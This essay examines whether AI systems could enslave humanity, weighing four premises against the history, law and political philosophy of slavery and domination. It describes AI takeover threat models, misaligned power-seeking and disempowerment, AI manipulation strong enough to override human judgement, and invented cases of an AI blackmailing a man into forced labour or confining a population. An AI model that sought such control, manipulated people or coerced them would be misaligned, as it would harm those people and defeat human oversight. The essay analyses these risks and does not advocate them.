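# Could machines enslave humanity? Meaning, ability and motive

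## What the claim says and what must be true for it

The enslavement of humanity by machines is a hypothetical future in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain control over people and hold them as slaves. Writers have described versions of it since the nineteenth century. In some, people work for machines under threat, while in others they live comfortably, like pets, but have no say in how they live. Whether the claim is true depends on which version it refers to, what AI systems could do to people, and what they would gain by it.

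### From Aristotle to Minsky

The oldest remark on the subject counts against the idea that ruling machines would want slaves. Around 350 BC, Aristotle wrote in *Politics* that a household needs instruments, some lifeless, like a ship's rudder, and some living, like the look-out man. He called a slave "a living possession". If a shuttle could weave and a plectrum could play the lyre with no hand to guide them, he wrote, "chief workmen would not want servants, nor masters slaves". On this reasoning, masters keep slaves because tools do not move by themselves, and a machine that ruled people would presumably have plenty of tools that do. But Aristotle added that a shuttle makes something, whereas a slave helps the master to live. Someone whose looms ran themselves might therefore still want attendants.

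The English writer Samuel Butler imagined people as the slaves of machines. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to the Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, he argued that machines were developing as species do, with people as their breeders, and that people were "creating our own successors". In time, people would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. He thought machines might one day reproduce without help, but only in the distant future.

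The tone is playful (Butler imagines "a fertile union between two steam engines"). At the end, he calls for the destruction of every machine and adds that if people find this impossible, "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". This is a different claim from the one about horses and dogs, because people can be unable to do without machines even if nobody rules them. Butler returned to the comparison with horses and dogs nine years later in the novel *Erewhon*, where a fictional author scolds people who hold the comfortable view for accepting "so dishonourable a future".

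The Czech writer Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* depicts forced labour in the plain sense. Its robots are factory-made workers of artificial flesh who rise against their makers and kill every human except a builder named Alquist, whom they spare because "He works with his hands like the Robots". Their leader tells him, "You will work! You will build for us! You will serve us!" In the epilogue the robots discover that they cannot make more of their own kind. Eight million have died in a year, and the formula for making them has burnt. They threaten to kill Alquist, and when he tells them to go ahead, they ask him to name his price and offer him the earth. He cannot help them because he never knew the formula. Fiction proves nothing about real machines, but the play lays out the choices that a machine master would face. The robots try killing, then compulsion, and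 offer payment when threats fail to move a man who does not mind dying.

The best-known modern version comes from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a Life magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quotes him as saying, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Minsky and his colleagues were talking about computers that people had put in charge of a nation's economy or its nuclear defences. When Darrach raised the possibility of unplugging such a machine, Minsky answered that switching off a system on which a country relies "is like cutting off its food supply". In the scenario he described, people lose control because they depend on the computer, and this can happen without any malice on its part.

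The remark is weak evidence, partly because pets, unlike slaves, mostly do no work. The same article reports Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Other researchers told Darrach that fifteen years was more realistic, which was also wrong. Peter Hart, who helped build the robot, recalled in Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues' *Shakey* (2017) that the journalist "seemed to hyperventilate a bit".

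### Terms, and what AI can do in December 2026

Three terms recur in the modern discussion. An AI agent is an AI system that acts towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser, email or money. A superintelligence is an AI that is far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want. The usual example of misalignment comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In it, an AI built to make paperclips uses people as raw material because nothing in its goal rules that out. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) retells this example.

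None of this requires a machine with feelings. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it a common misconception that a misaligned AI must be conscious to pose a threat, since developers train AI systems to behave strategically whether or not the systems experience anything. Saying that an AI "wants" something can simply mean that its behaviour reliably steers towards some outcome, and the claim requires an AI to want things only in this sense.

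Today's AI systems fall short of superintelligence, but they are far more capable than those of two years ago. As of December 2026, AI agents work alone or in large teams and complete programming jobs that would take a skilled engineer a day or longer. They browse the web, send email and make purchases on their users' behalf. AI has settled well-known open questions in mathematics. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, The Decoder reported that month. AI also writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing part of their research. More than a billion people use it. Developers' methods for aligning and monitoring these systems remain imperfect.

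### The four premises

For machines to enslave humanity, four things would have to be true:

1. AI systems could gain lasting control over people.
2. They would want something that such control gives.
3. Enslaving people would serve them better than paying, persuading, ignoring, replacing or killing them.
4. The resulting condition would deserve the name slavery.

The claim requires all four conditions, so it can be no more probable than the least probable of them. Its probability is the chance of control, multiplied by the chance of a motive given control, the chance that enslavement is the best option given both, and the chance that the result is slavery given the other three. If each of these were one half, the claim's probability would be one in sixteen. Nobody has good figures for any of them, so the example is only an illustration, but it shows why someone can be very worried about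 AI taking control and still think enslavement unlikely.

Enslavement requires control, meaning power over people: the ability to make them do what they otherwise would not. This is more specific than the usual sense of power in the literature on AI risk, which is whatever helps many kinds of agent to pursue many kinds of goal, such as money or advanced technology. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that if an AI gained a great deal of power in this usual sense, people would not necessarily lose theirs, and that writers on the subject have mostly neglected this second step. The control must also last. People often hand over decisions while keeping the means to take them back, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. If AI agents ran companies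 and would profit from forced labour, but their owners could still replace them, only the premise about control would fail. Experts disagree sharply about how likely that premise is to hold. Bales reports that Yann LeCun has called the existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous", while Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, take it seriously.

An AI could also have control but no use for it. The usual argument for a motive is that some AI systems will choose actions because they promote a goal, and many of these systems will seek power because it helps with almost any goal. Dung goes further in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, holding that disempowering humanity is itself useful for a large range of misaligned goals. Bales lists several ways this might not happen. For instance, training might leave a system with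 something like moral limits on the means it uses, or developers might control its goals well enough to secure a minimal respect for people. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that a system that treats people as an obstacle has a reason to take away their power to interfere. A slaveholder also wants something from the slave, and the argument does not give the system a reason to want anything from people afterwards. The motive to enslave could instead come from a human. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that any one of several people with access to a sufficiently capable and obedient AI could try to subjugate everyone else. That would be enslavement by people using AI, and it would not require the AI to be misaligned.

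People most often skip the part of the claim that compares enslavement with other options. Suppose an AI has firm control and wants something that people could provide. It might pay them and avoid having to guard them. It might persuade them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that a sufficiently clever system could talk people into leaving it plugged in, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a fear of manipulation so effective that it reliably overrides human judgement. The AI might also build machines to do the work, like Aristotle's shuttle. If it needs nothing from people, it might leave them alone, or kill them if they are in the way. The premise fails if any one of these options suits the AI better than enslavement.

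Enslaving people might be a machine's best option under some conditions. Butler's machines cannot repair or reproduce themselves, so they have a reason to keep people, and if those people refused to work for pay, compulsion might look attractive. But people could also withhold the work the machines need. The dependence that makes slaves valuable to a machine also weakens its control over them, so the premises about control and advantage are in some tension.

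The claim also depends on what counts as slavery. In international law, slavery is the condition of a person over whom someone exercises any of the powers that go with ownership. Sparrow uses the word far more broadly, arguing that even people kept as contented pets by a friendly superintelligence would be its slaves, because it could interfere with them whenever it chose. Some conditions between these two definitions are bad, or at least disturbing, but not obviously slavery. Bales separates three forms of human disempowerment: domination, where AI systems hold illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, where people lose the capacity to build decent lives; and disenfranchisement, where humanity no longer influences the direction of civilisation. People could be disenfranchised and still be, in the words of *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, "numerous and materially prosperous". Even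 if an AI had control, wanted something from people and did best by keeping them under tight direction, the outcome could resemble guardianship more than ownership.

How much must be true for the claim to hold depends on what "enslave" means. In Sparrow's sense, control is enough, regardless of what the AI wants or whether slaves would be useful to it. The legal meaning, and the ordinary one that involves forced work, require all four premises. Two people could therefore agree on every prediction about what AI will do and still disagree about whether it will enslave anyone.

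### What researchers on AI risk write about instead

Specialists in AI risk seldom discuss enslavement. Bales observes that concern about extinction has driven much of the discussion of extreme risks from AI, and Dung's abstract gives extinction as its example of permanent disempowerment. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a school of thought according to which an uncontrolled superintelligence would almost certainly end human civilisation, and probably all human life. *Misalignment or misuse?* names three catastrophes: a loss of control over humanity's future, a disenfranchisement that deprives people of the capacity to flourish, and extinction. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), several frontier AI companies have written concerns about loss of control into their safety policies.

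Sparrow is an exception, and states that a number of eminent authorities believe AI may "enslave—perhaps even destroy" humanity. The quotations Sparrow then gives are milder. The computer scientist Stuart Russell speaks of a potential risk to the human species, and the physicist Max Tegmark speaks of machines that outsmart people and take control, but neither passage mentions slavery.

This silence is probably because most of these researchers picture a system with better sources of labour than human beings, so the question of slaves hardly comes up. It does not show that enslavement is impossible, but it does mean that their work bears mainly on control and motive. The useful evidence on whether enslavement would ever be the best option, and on what would count as slavery, is mostly older than AI and comes from the law, history and economics of slavery among people.

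## What counts as slavery in law and history

Article 1 of the Slavery Convention, which the League of Nations adopted in 1926, defines slavery as "the status or condition of a person" over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". "Status" refers to a person's position in law and "condition" to their situation in fact, so a person can be a slave even in a country whose law recognises no slaves. The word "any" means that a master does not need every power an owner has over property. The legal scholar Jean Allain notes in *Slavery Convention*, an introduction to the treaty for the United Nations, that states repeated the definition in substance in a second treaty in 1956 and in the 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court.

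### Forced labour, debt bondage and serfdom

Forced labour has its own treaty, the 1930 Forced Labour Convention of the International Labour Organization (ILO). It covers any work or service "exacted from any person under the menace of any penalty" for which that person "has not offered himself voluntarily". The worker doesn't have to be confined or held for long, so a single afternoon's work could qualify. The convention exempts some public purposes, including military conscription and prison labour.

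The 1956 Supplementary Convention added several "practices similar to slavery". In debt bondage, a debtor pledges their own work, or that of someone under their control, as security for a debt. The arrangement becomes bondage if the fair value of the work does not go towards paying the debt, or if the length and nature of the work are left open. A serf is a tenant whom law, custom or agreement binds to live and work on another person's land and to provide some fixed service, "whether for reward or not", with no freedom to change that status. A serf can therefore be paid. The treaty also covers forms of forced marriage and the handing over of children for exploitation.

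These categories overlap, and diplomacy partly explains how they were divided. Allain recounts that the drafters of the 1956 treaty first called the practices it covers "servitude". They dropped the term because the Universal Declaration of Human Rights had already ruled out servitude altogether, while the new treaty asked governments only to end the practices "progressively and as soon as possible". In 1953, the UN Secretary-General had doubted that a new treaty was needed, because he thought the 1926 definition already covered most of these practices.

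The ILO's latest estimate is that about 27.6 million people were in forced labour on any given day in 2021, or between three and four of every thousand people alive. Human Trafficking Search's *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* (2022), a repost of the announcement, attributes 86% of cases to the private sector and 14% to states. The more familiar figure of 50 million, used in UN News' *50 million people in modern slavery* (2022), also includes about 22 million people in forced marriages. Walk Free's *Global findings*, from a human rights group that worked on the estimate with the ILO, gives the total as 49.6 million and describes modern slavery as an umbrella term. The figures therefore do not show how many people are slaves under the 1926 definition.

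### Ownership where nobody can own a person

The 1926 definition is difficult to interpret where the law allows nobody to own a person, because it is unclear what an owner's powers over a person would be. Allain gathered about two dozen specialists in property law, the history of slavery and modern slavery to work this out, according to *Human Trafficking*, a briefing paper he wrote for the Northern Ireland Assembly. In March 2012 the group, the Research Network on the Legal Parameters of Slavery, adopted *The Bellagio–Harvard Guidelines on the Legal Parameters of Slavery*.

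The group answered that slavery depends on possession. An owner must have hold of a thing before using, selling or lending it, and the same is true of a person. Slavery therefore requires control over someone "such as a person might control a thing". The control must significantly deprive the person of liberty for a period whose end they cannot know, and the controller must intend to exploit them "through the use, management, profit, transfer or disposal of that person". A master can keep hold of someone without chains, by withholding identity documents or cutting off access to the police and the courts. Once possession exists, buying the person, living off their work, leaving them to an heir or working them to exhaustion are further acts of slavery.

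Under the Guidelines, employers who make "legitimate decisions about the management of workers" exercise control, but not the kind that amounts to possession. Forced labour, debt bondage and serfdom count as slavery only when such possession is present. Scholars and campaigners wrote the Guidelines, which are not legally binding, but the Inter-American Court of Human Rights drew on them in a 2016 judgment about workers on a Brazilian ranch.

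Courts had already applied the 1926 definition to people whom nobody legally owned. In the best-known international case, Bosnian Serb soldiers held Muslim women and girls in and around the town of Foča during the war of the 1990s. One of the soldiers, Radomir Kovač, kept girls in his flat, raped them and later sold some of them. He had no legal title to them, but the trial judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) found that "he possessed them, owned them and had complete control over their fate" (quoted in the Case Matrix Network's collection of international criminal law). In 2002 the appeals judges upheld his 20-year sentence and the 28-year sentence of his co-defendant Dragoljub Kunarac, according to the ICTY press release *Sentencing Judgement in the Kunarac, Kovac and Vukovic (Foca) Case* (2002).

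The appeals judges listed signs of slavery for courts to look for in *Kunarac et al* (2002), from the IRMCT, the body that took over the tribunal's work. The signs include control of a person's movement and surroundings, psychological control, steps to prevent escape, force or threats, a claim to exclusive control, cruel treatment, control of sexuality and forced labour. Duration counts as evidence, but there is no minimum. Prosecutors need not prove that the victim did not consent. The judges also repeated a passage from the 1947 trial of Oswald Pohl, who ran the SS office in charge of concentration camp labour, according to which "there is no such thing as benevolent slavery", even if slaves are well fed, well clothed and comfortably housed.

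The High Court of Australia's *The Queen v Tang* (2008) tested the definition on much less violent facts. Wei Tang owned a licensed brothel in Melbourne where five Thai women worked. All five had agreed to come to Australia to work as prostitutes. A syndicate in which Tang had a share paid recruiters A$20,000 for each of four of them. Each woman owed about A$45,000, which she worked off at A$50 per customer. She therefore had to serve up to 900 customers in four to six months, working six days a week. Since each customer paid A$110, a woman who served 900 brought in A$99,000 before she was free of the debt. If she also worked on the seventh day, she could keep A$50 per customer for that day.

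Nobody locked the women in, and they had enough food and medical care. But Tang kept their passports and return tickets, and they feared the immigration authorities and had been told not to go out alone. The two who paid off their debts got their passports back and could choose their hours. A jury convicted Tang of possessing and using slaves, and the High Court of Australia upheld the convictions. It cited the power to buy the women, use them almost without restriction, control their movements and take their work without fair payment. The Chief Justice thought the purchase could explain the other powers. He also warned that "harsh and exploitative conditions of labour do not of themselves amount to slavery". Tang was the first person convicted under Australia's anti-slavery laws, according to the court's summary, *The Queen v Wei Tang* (2008).

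In *Siliadin v France* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights had read the definition more narrowly. It found that a domestic worker was not a slave because the couple she worked for had not exercised "a genuine right of legal ownership" over her. The Australian judges replied that nobody in France could have such a right, so its absence did not show that she wasn't a slave. Their argument is better, because on the narrow reading nobody could be a slave once every country had abolished legal slavery. Allain reports that international courts now agree that the definition applies even without legal title.

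### Slavery as social death

The sociologist Orlando Patterson, who signed the 2012 guidelines, had earlier proposed a definition that does not mention ownership. In *Slavery and Social Death* (1982), a comparison of slaveholding societies from antiquity to the nineteenth century, he called slavery "the permanent, violent domination of natally alienated and generally dishonored persons". Natal alienation is the loss of every claim that comes with birth. Slaves had parents and children, but nobody was obliged to respect those ties, and a master could sell a child away from its mother. Dishonour meant that slaves had no standing of their own, while the master's standing rose with the number of people under him. Many slaves were war captives whose lives the victors had spared, but they were socially dead because they had a place in society only through their master.

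Patterson thought property was a poor test of who was a slave. People have property-like claims in others whom nobody would call slaves, as when one football club sells a player to another. Some slaves also did not look like property. Slaves of the Ottoman sultans commanded armies and governed provinces, and some were rich, yet the sultan could have them killed at will.

The legal tests cover some of this. The Guidelines treat it as evidence of slavery when a mother's condition passes to her daughter, or when a master forces a new religion or language on someone. But courts look mainly at what one party does to another, while Patterson's definition also includes the victim's loss of standing in the eyes of everyone else. His definition also has less to do with work. In some of the societies he studied, slaves produced little, and owners kept them mostly for prestige. If that is right, someone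 with no need for labour could still have a reason to keep slaves, though an AI would have this reason only if it cared about prestige.

Patterson's account makes the enslavement of all humanity harder to imagine, because it defines slaves as outsiders in a society of people who are not slaves. If a machine ruled everyone alike, people would still recognise one another's family ties and honour, unless the machine deliberately broke up families and communities. The nearest historical case is Sparta's helots, a conquered population who farmed for their conquerors under threat of violence. They kept their families and villages, and an ancient writer placed them between free people and slaves. A whole people in that position might be closer to serfdom than to social death.

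### Whether a machine can be a master

An AI system cannot own anything, because no legal system recognises it as a person. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a lawyer's commentary on a marketplace where AI agents hire people, points out that any contract an agent makes must therefore belong to someone else, such as its developer, the company that holds the account or the platform.

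A company is a legal person, so an AI might get around this by running one and controlling its buildings and bank accounts. The commentary cites a 1986 book by the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, who imagined a company that replaces its staff with machines, leaves its decisions to computers and finally buys back all its own shares. It would then have no human owners or workers, and Dan-Cohen argued that nothing in corporate law prevented this. Organisations have legally owned people in the past, though humans made the decisions. Roman cities had public slaves, and in the eighteenth century an Anglican missionary society owned hundreds of people on sugar plantations in Barbados.

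Whether an AI could hold legal title to people hardly matters for slavery. Kovač and Tang could not legally own anyone either, but courts found that they had held slaves because of the powers they exercised. An AI that held people's passports, decided where they slept and took the proceeds of their work would exercise the same powers. Judges at the UN-backed tribunal in Cambodia, quoted by the Case Matrix Network, held that outright ownership of human beings lasts only with some endorsement from society, above all through its legal system. An AI that controlled a legislature could secure that endorsement and so gain even something like title.

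The 1926 definition also does not require a human master. It defines a slave as a person over whom powers of ownership "are exercised", without specifying who exercises them, though the drafters cannot have had machines in mind. The Guidelines, by contrast, describe one person controlling another, and criminal law is stricter still. Australia's code defines slavery as a condition, but makes it an offence for "a person" to possess a slave intentionally. Under such a law, a court could find that someone was a slave but have nobody to convict if a machine held them.

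Slavery also requires intent. The appeals judges in the Foča case required "the intentional exercise of a power attaching to the right of ownership". The High Court of Australia's ruling in Tang's case shows how little this requires. The lower court had wanted proof that Tang thought of the women as mere property, but six of the seven High Court judges held that it was enough that she knew the facts that made the women slaves and meant to possess and use them. She did not need to know what slavery was or to have any opinion about her rights. The seventh judge, Michael Kirby, sided with the lower court, arguing that such a serious crime called for a more demanding test.

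An AI could plausibly meet the majority's test, at least in its behaviour. Suppose it records where each worker is, keeps their passports because workers with passports leave, and adds guards after an escape. Its conduct is aimed at keeping them, in the same thin sense that a chess program is trying to win. If it held people to get something from them, it could also meet the Guidelines' further requirement of an intent to exploit, in the same sense. Kirby's test would be harder to meet because it depends on how the master regards the slave, and it is unclear whether an AI regards anyone in any way.

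A criminal court might well reject this. Under Australia's criminal code, conduct is voluntary only when it comes from the will of the person doing it, and an AI is not a person and may have no will in the relevant sense. The people behind the AI may not be liable either. According to JURIST, an AI agent with a broad goal can tell someone to break the law when its user neither wrote nor saw the instruction and could not have foreseen it.

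But intent serves a different purpose in the definition of slavery than in a criminal trial, where it protects defendants from punishment for things they did not mean to do. In the definition, it mainly distinguishes holding a person for use from controlling them by accident or for some other purpose. An AI's behaviour can show that difference whether or not the AI has experiences, and the captive's situation is the same either way. So even if no court could convict a machine, it can be a master in the sense that matters for the fourth premise, that the resulting condition would deserve the name slavery.

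### Five test cases

The cases below are invented. The verdicts apply the 1926 and 1930 definitions as interpreted in court rulings and the Guidelines. Each verdict depends on the facts given, and the last column shows what would change the finding on slavery.

| Case | Forced labour? | Slavery? | What would change the finding on slavery |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI hires a shop worker, sets her shifts and pays her. She can resign. | No | No | The AI takes her passport and makes her work off a debt that never shrinks |
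| An AI threatens to publish a man's private messages unless he runs errands for it. He keeps his home and his job. | Yes | No | The AI comes to decide where he lives, whom he sees and when he sleeps, with no end in sight |
| An AI keeps a population in a reserve. They have food and no work, and cannot leave. | No | Probably not | The AI trades them, breeds them or experiments on them |
| An AI governs a country and nobody can remove it. People choose their jobs and move about freely. | No | No | The AI assigns people to places and work and punishes them for leaving |
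| Human owners hold prisoners in a labour camp, where software sets the quotas. | Yes | Yes | The prisoners become free to leave |

The shop worker is clearly not enslaved. The machine that manages her may be unpleasant and may watch her more closely than any person could, but it has no power over her outside the job. A human manager with the same powers would not be enslaving her either.

The blackmailed man is in forced labour because he works under threat of exposure, which counts as a penalty, and has not volunteered. The threat need not be physical, nor the work hard, and the 1930 wording, like that of 1926, does not specify who must make the threat. This is a crime, but it is not enslavement, because the AI controls some of his actions but does not possess him. It is the easiest of the harmful cases to bring about, since the AI needs only a secret and a way to send messages.

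The reserve is the hardest case. The AI controls where the inhabitants go and what surrounds them, and they cannot know when this will end. That is most of what possession involves. The phrase "any or all" suggests that possession alone might be enough, and Australia's code makes possessing a slave a separate offence from using one. But the Guidelines require an intent to exploit, and in another passage from the Case Matrix Network, the Cambodian tribunal held that judges must above all look for facts that show a victim "reduced to a commodity". Nobody uses, sells or profits from the people in the reserve. The remark about benevolent slavery does not settle the matter, because the judges in the Pohl case were writing about prisoners who worked, and they said that what would remain after every kindness was "compulsory uncompensated labour".

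The reserve is therefore better described as unlawful imprisonment on an enormous scale than as slavery, though a court could reasonably disagree. Patterson's test is also inconclusive. The inhabitants would be permanently under another's power, but if they lived among their own families and kept their customs, they would not be socially dead. The classification matters because the inhabitants resemble the pets in Minsky's remark, which is probably the most familiar picture of life under machines.

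The country under an AI government has a rough precedent. In 1966, some states tried to get a UN council to treat apartheid and colonialism as slavery or as practices similar to it, but according to Allain the attempt failed. People under both systems, like those under the AI government, had rulers they had not chosen and could not vote out. Both systems also involved a good deal of forced labour, which the AI government in the example does not use. If they did not count as slavery in law, a government that leaves people free to work and move as they like does not either. People under the AI government would still be unfree according to the philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, on which an unchecked power over people makes them unfree even if it never interferes with them.

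In the labour camp, the owners are the masters and the software is their overseer. The Guidelines describe a similar arrangement, in which a brothel owner leaves the day-to-day running to a manager, and treat it as evidence of how a person is being used, not as an excuse for the owner. Plantation owners also often relied on hired overseers and on drivers who were themselves slaves. Software that sets quotas without rest may make the camp crueller, but the owners are still the ones enslaving people, not the machines.

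That could change if the owners died and the software kept running the camp, selling its products and paying the guards. The prisoners would still be slaves under the 1926 definition, and the software would now be exercising the owners' powers without a human master. A prosecutor could charge the guards, but if machines did the guarding too, there would be nobody to put on trial.

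## Whether a kind master is still a master

Under the 1926 definition, a person is a slave only if someone exercises a power of ownership over them. In an older use of the word, it is enough that someone holds that power. In ancient Rome, a slave whose master let him do as he pleased was still a slave, because the master could change his mind at any time. Philip Pettit built a theory of political freedom on this example, and Robert Sparrow has used that theory to argue that a superintelligence would enslave people however well it treated them.

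### Freedom as having no master

Pettit's theory is called republican after the Roman republic and the later writers who admired it. In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, he gave three conditions for domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices the other is in a position to make.

Interference covers more than force. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) includes removing an option, penalizing it, deceiving someone about it, and credibly threatening to do any of these. Honest argument is not on the list, so an AI would interfere with people if it manipulated them, but not if it changed their minds by giving them good reasons.

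Interference is "arbitrary" in the technical sense if the person interfering can do so or not as they please, without having to consider the interests or opinions of those affected. In his later work Pettit mostly uses "uncontrolled" instead, and in his 2026 paper he explains that an arbitrary power is an unchecked one, which need not be unfair. A master who always decides fairly still has arbitrary power if nothing would stop him from deciding unfairly.

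Interference does not dominate a person who controls it. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, gives the example of someone who wants to drink less and gives a friend the key to the alcohol cabinet, agreeing that the friend will return it only at a day's notice. If the friend refuses to hand it over tonight, that is interference, but on the drinker's terms. Keeping the key without such an agreement would be domination, even if the friend did it out of kindness.

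The philosopher Isaiah Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors. Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut them. This requirement distinguishes the republican theory from the more familiar one, on which people are free as long as nobody interferes with them.

Pettit asks for enough protection in the basic liberties, such as speaking one's mind, moving house and changing jobs, rather than complete protection in every choice. People have enough if they pass what he calls the eyeball test, meaning they can look one another in the eye without anyone's power to interfere giving them good reason for fear or deference. The test depends on whether they have such a reason, however brave or timid they are, so a slave who dares to stare down his master still fails it.

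### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow applies the theory to the future that Minsky thought people would be lucky to get. His argument has four premises:

1. A superintelligence could interfere in people's choices, and people could not stop it.
2. This would be just as true of a friendly superintelligence.
3. Anyone who can interfere in people's choices unchecked dominates them, even without ever doing so.
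4. People who live under such domination are slaves.

He concludes that making AI friendly would not solve the problem, and that people should reconsider whether to do AI research at all if it might lead to a superintelligence.

Sparrow takes his premise about power from the writers on superintelligence he is criticising. He says it is "an article of faith" among them that a superintelligent machine could defeat any human attempt to limit it. Today's AI systems do not have this power over humanity. Pettit distinguishes living under an agent that can interfere with you, which is domination, from living in a world where such an agent might appear, which is a risk to be taken as seriously as its probability warrants.

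The premise could also be false of a superintelligence if something equally strong held it in check. Republicans have traditionally dealt with powerful rulers by dividing power among bodies that can block one another, and several AI systems might block one another in the same way on people's behalf. But if those systems could agree among themselves, people would again face a power that nothing held in check.

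There are two objections to the premise about friendliness. The first is that a friendly AI might ask people what they want and then do it, like a civil service. Sparrow replies that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason", meaning that rulers must justify what they do and people can stop them if the justification fails. The final check on a government is that its citizens can overthrow it. A superintelligence that held a referendum on everything and obeyed every result would be obeying only because it chose to. This reply is convincing as long as people have no way to stop the machine. If they could stop it, the consultation would be a form of control, but their freedom would then depend on that power and not on the AI's friendliness.

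The other objection is that developers might build an AI that never wants to harm people. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions "to their limits". He answers that such an AI could still harm people if it wanted to, and that it therefore dominates them. People would be free only if the AI were incapable of wanting to act against their interests. He doubts that such a machine would count as an agent, or that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. He also worries that a machine with a fixed idea of people's interests might be wrong about them.

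This is the weakest part of his case. According to Simpson, Pettit has accepted that an inner restraint can be enough if it is disabling, as a phobia is. Someone with a paralysing fear of blood cannot stab you at will. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, points out that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun and are still agents. So an AI with the right kind of incapacity would make the premise false. It would have to be unable to override people, not just unable to hurt them, because an AI that could not wish anyone harm might still run their lives for their own good. Developers cannot yet reliably build either incapacity into AI systems.

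Philosophers disagree about whether an unused power is enough for domination. Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter think that a theory of non-interference can explain everything that is bad about living under a master, as long as it accounts for how likely interference is. Kramer imagines a giant who could crush everyone nearby but spends his days foraging and meditating. He thinks the giant dominates his neighbours without making them any less free. *Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012) argues that Pettit's answer to these critics leads to a dilemma, in which one option is to concede that people lose no freedom under domination they regard as good for them, a concession that would cover contented pets.

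The two theories seldom differ on real cases involving human masters, because even a kind master may have bad moods, fall into debt, or die and leave a less kind heir. This probably gives the kindly master example some of its force. An AI might be far more dependable, and the more dependable it is, the more our judgment of it depends on its mere ability to interfere. Simpson notes that Kramer's giant does not make republican freedom impossible for people as they are, because no such giant exists and a state might restrain one that did. No state could restrain a superintelligence of the kind Sparrow describes.

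Finally, domination can fall far short of slavery. Pettit treats domination as a matter of degree. His example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government. The employer dominates the worker in that choice, but nobody would call the worker a slave. Roman writers treated the slave as the extreme case, someone who depended on another's will in everything. A superintelligence that could interfere in any choice would be close to that extreme, so calling its subjects slaves is easier to defend than calling the worker a slave. But masters also sold slaves, worked them and broke up their families, and Sparrow's argument does not show that a friendly AI's subjects would suffer any of this.

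### Luck's comparison with God

Luck thinks the argument proves too much. If people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist because it would dominate them, then by the same reasoning they should not want God to exist. Luck uses a minimal definition of God from the philosopher Richard Swinburne, that of a being who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore good. This God must be able to intervene in the world but need never have done so.

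Luck finds no difference between the AI and God that would condemn only the AI. God's goodness is not such a difference, because Sparrow holds that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. God might consult people before sending a flood, but they could not remove him from power if they disliked the result. God cannot want to do evil, yet few people conclude that he is not an agent. People also could not look God in the eye as equals.

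Anyone who hopes that God exists must therefore reject one of the premises, and Luck rejects the assumption that people should want to be completely free. To support this, Luck compares two futures. In both, people build a friendly superintelligence, grow decadent on the technology it gives them, and decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their comforts. In the first future, the AI cannot act against people's interests, and they destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against their interests, and it stops them. Luck thinks the second future is better, even though the AI dominates people in it. On this view, people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as they can have under a ruler who would interfere only when it was right to do so.

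Luck finds support in the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should keep some unchecked power over their children, because removing all of it would deprive the children of good care and intimacy. Luck claims only that domination is sometimes acceptable, not that adults are like children.

Luck disputes only whether domination by a friendly superintelligence would be bad, not whether it would occur. If Sparrow is right to call this domination slavery, Luck's position is that slavery to the right master might be acceptable. This odd-sounding idea has a religious precedent, since Saint Paul introduces himself in his letters as a slave of Christ. A republican could also accept the conclusion about God. The philosopher Thomas Nagel has written that he hopes there is no God.

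The story about the aliens is persuasive partly because readers know that the AI is right. People living under a real superintelligence would not know this. Governments that voters can remove also prevent crimes, so a ruler whom nobody can remove has an advantage only if nearly everyone has become corrupt at once. The comparison with parents has a similar weakness, because children grow up and courts can take them away from dangerous homes. Luck is also not especially confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler in practice.

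### Whether anyone passes the test

Simpson's objection is more damaging to the theory, because it implies that people already dominate one another and always will. He imagines a slave with three masters. No master is strong enough to interfere with the slave on his own, but any two together could. If one master is eager to interfere and the other two are kind, the slave clearly depends on the goodwill of the kind ones. If all three are kind, the slave still does as he likes only with their joint permission, and he would still be wise to stay on good terms with them.

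Simpson illustrates this with a Dalit, a member of the group once called untouchables, who draws water from a village well that higher castes also use. He is strong and has a knife, so he could fight off one attacker but not several. If everyone in the village has sincerely rejected the caste system, he is safe. But only the villagers' convictions have changed, and on Pettit's theory a master's convictions do not make his slave free. Everyone who lives among other people is in the same position, including kings and generals.

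A state cannot solve this, because it can protect people from their neighbours, but then someone must restrain the state. Pettit gives that job to the people, but Simpson argues that a people strong enough to restrain a state is also strong enough to crush any one of its members. Simpson concludes that freedom has to depend partly on other people's virtue.

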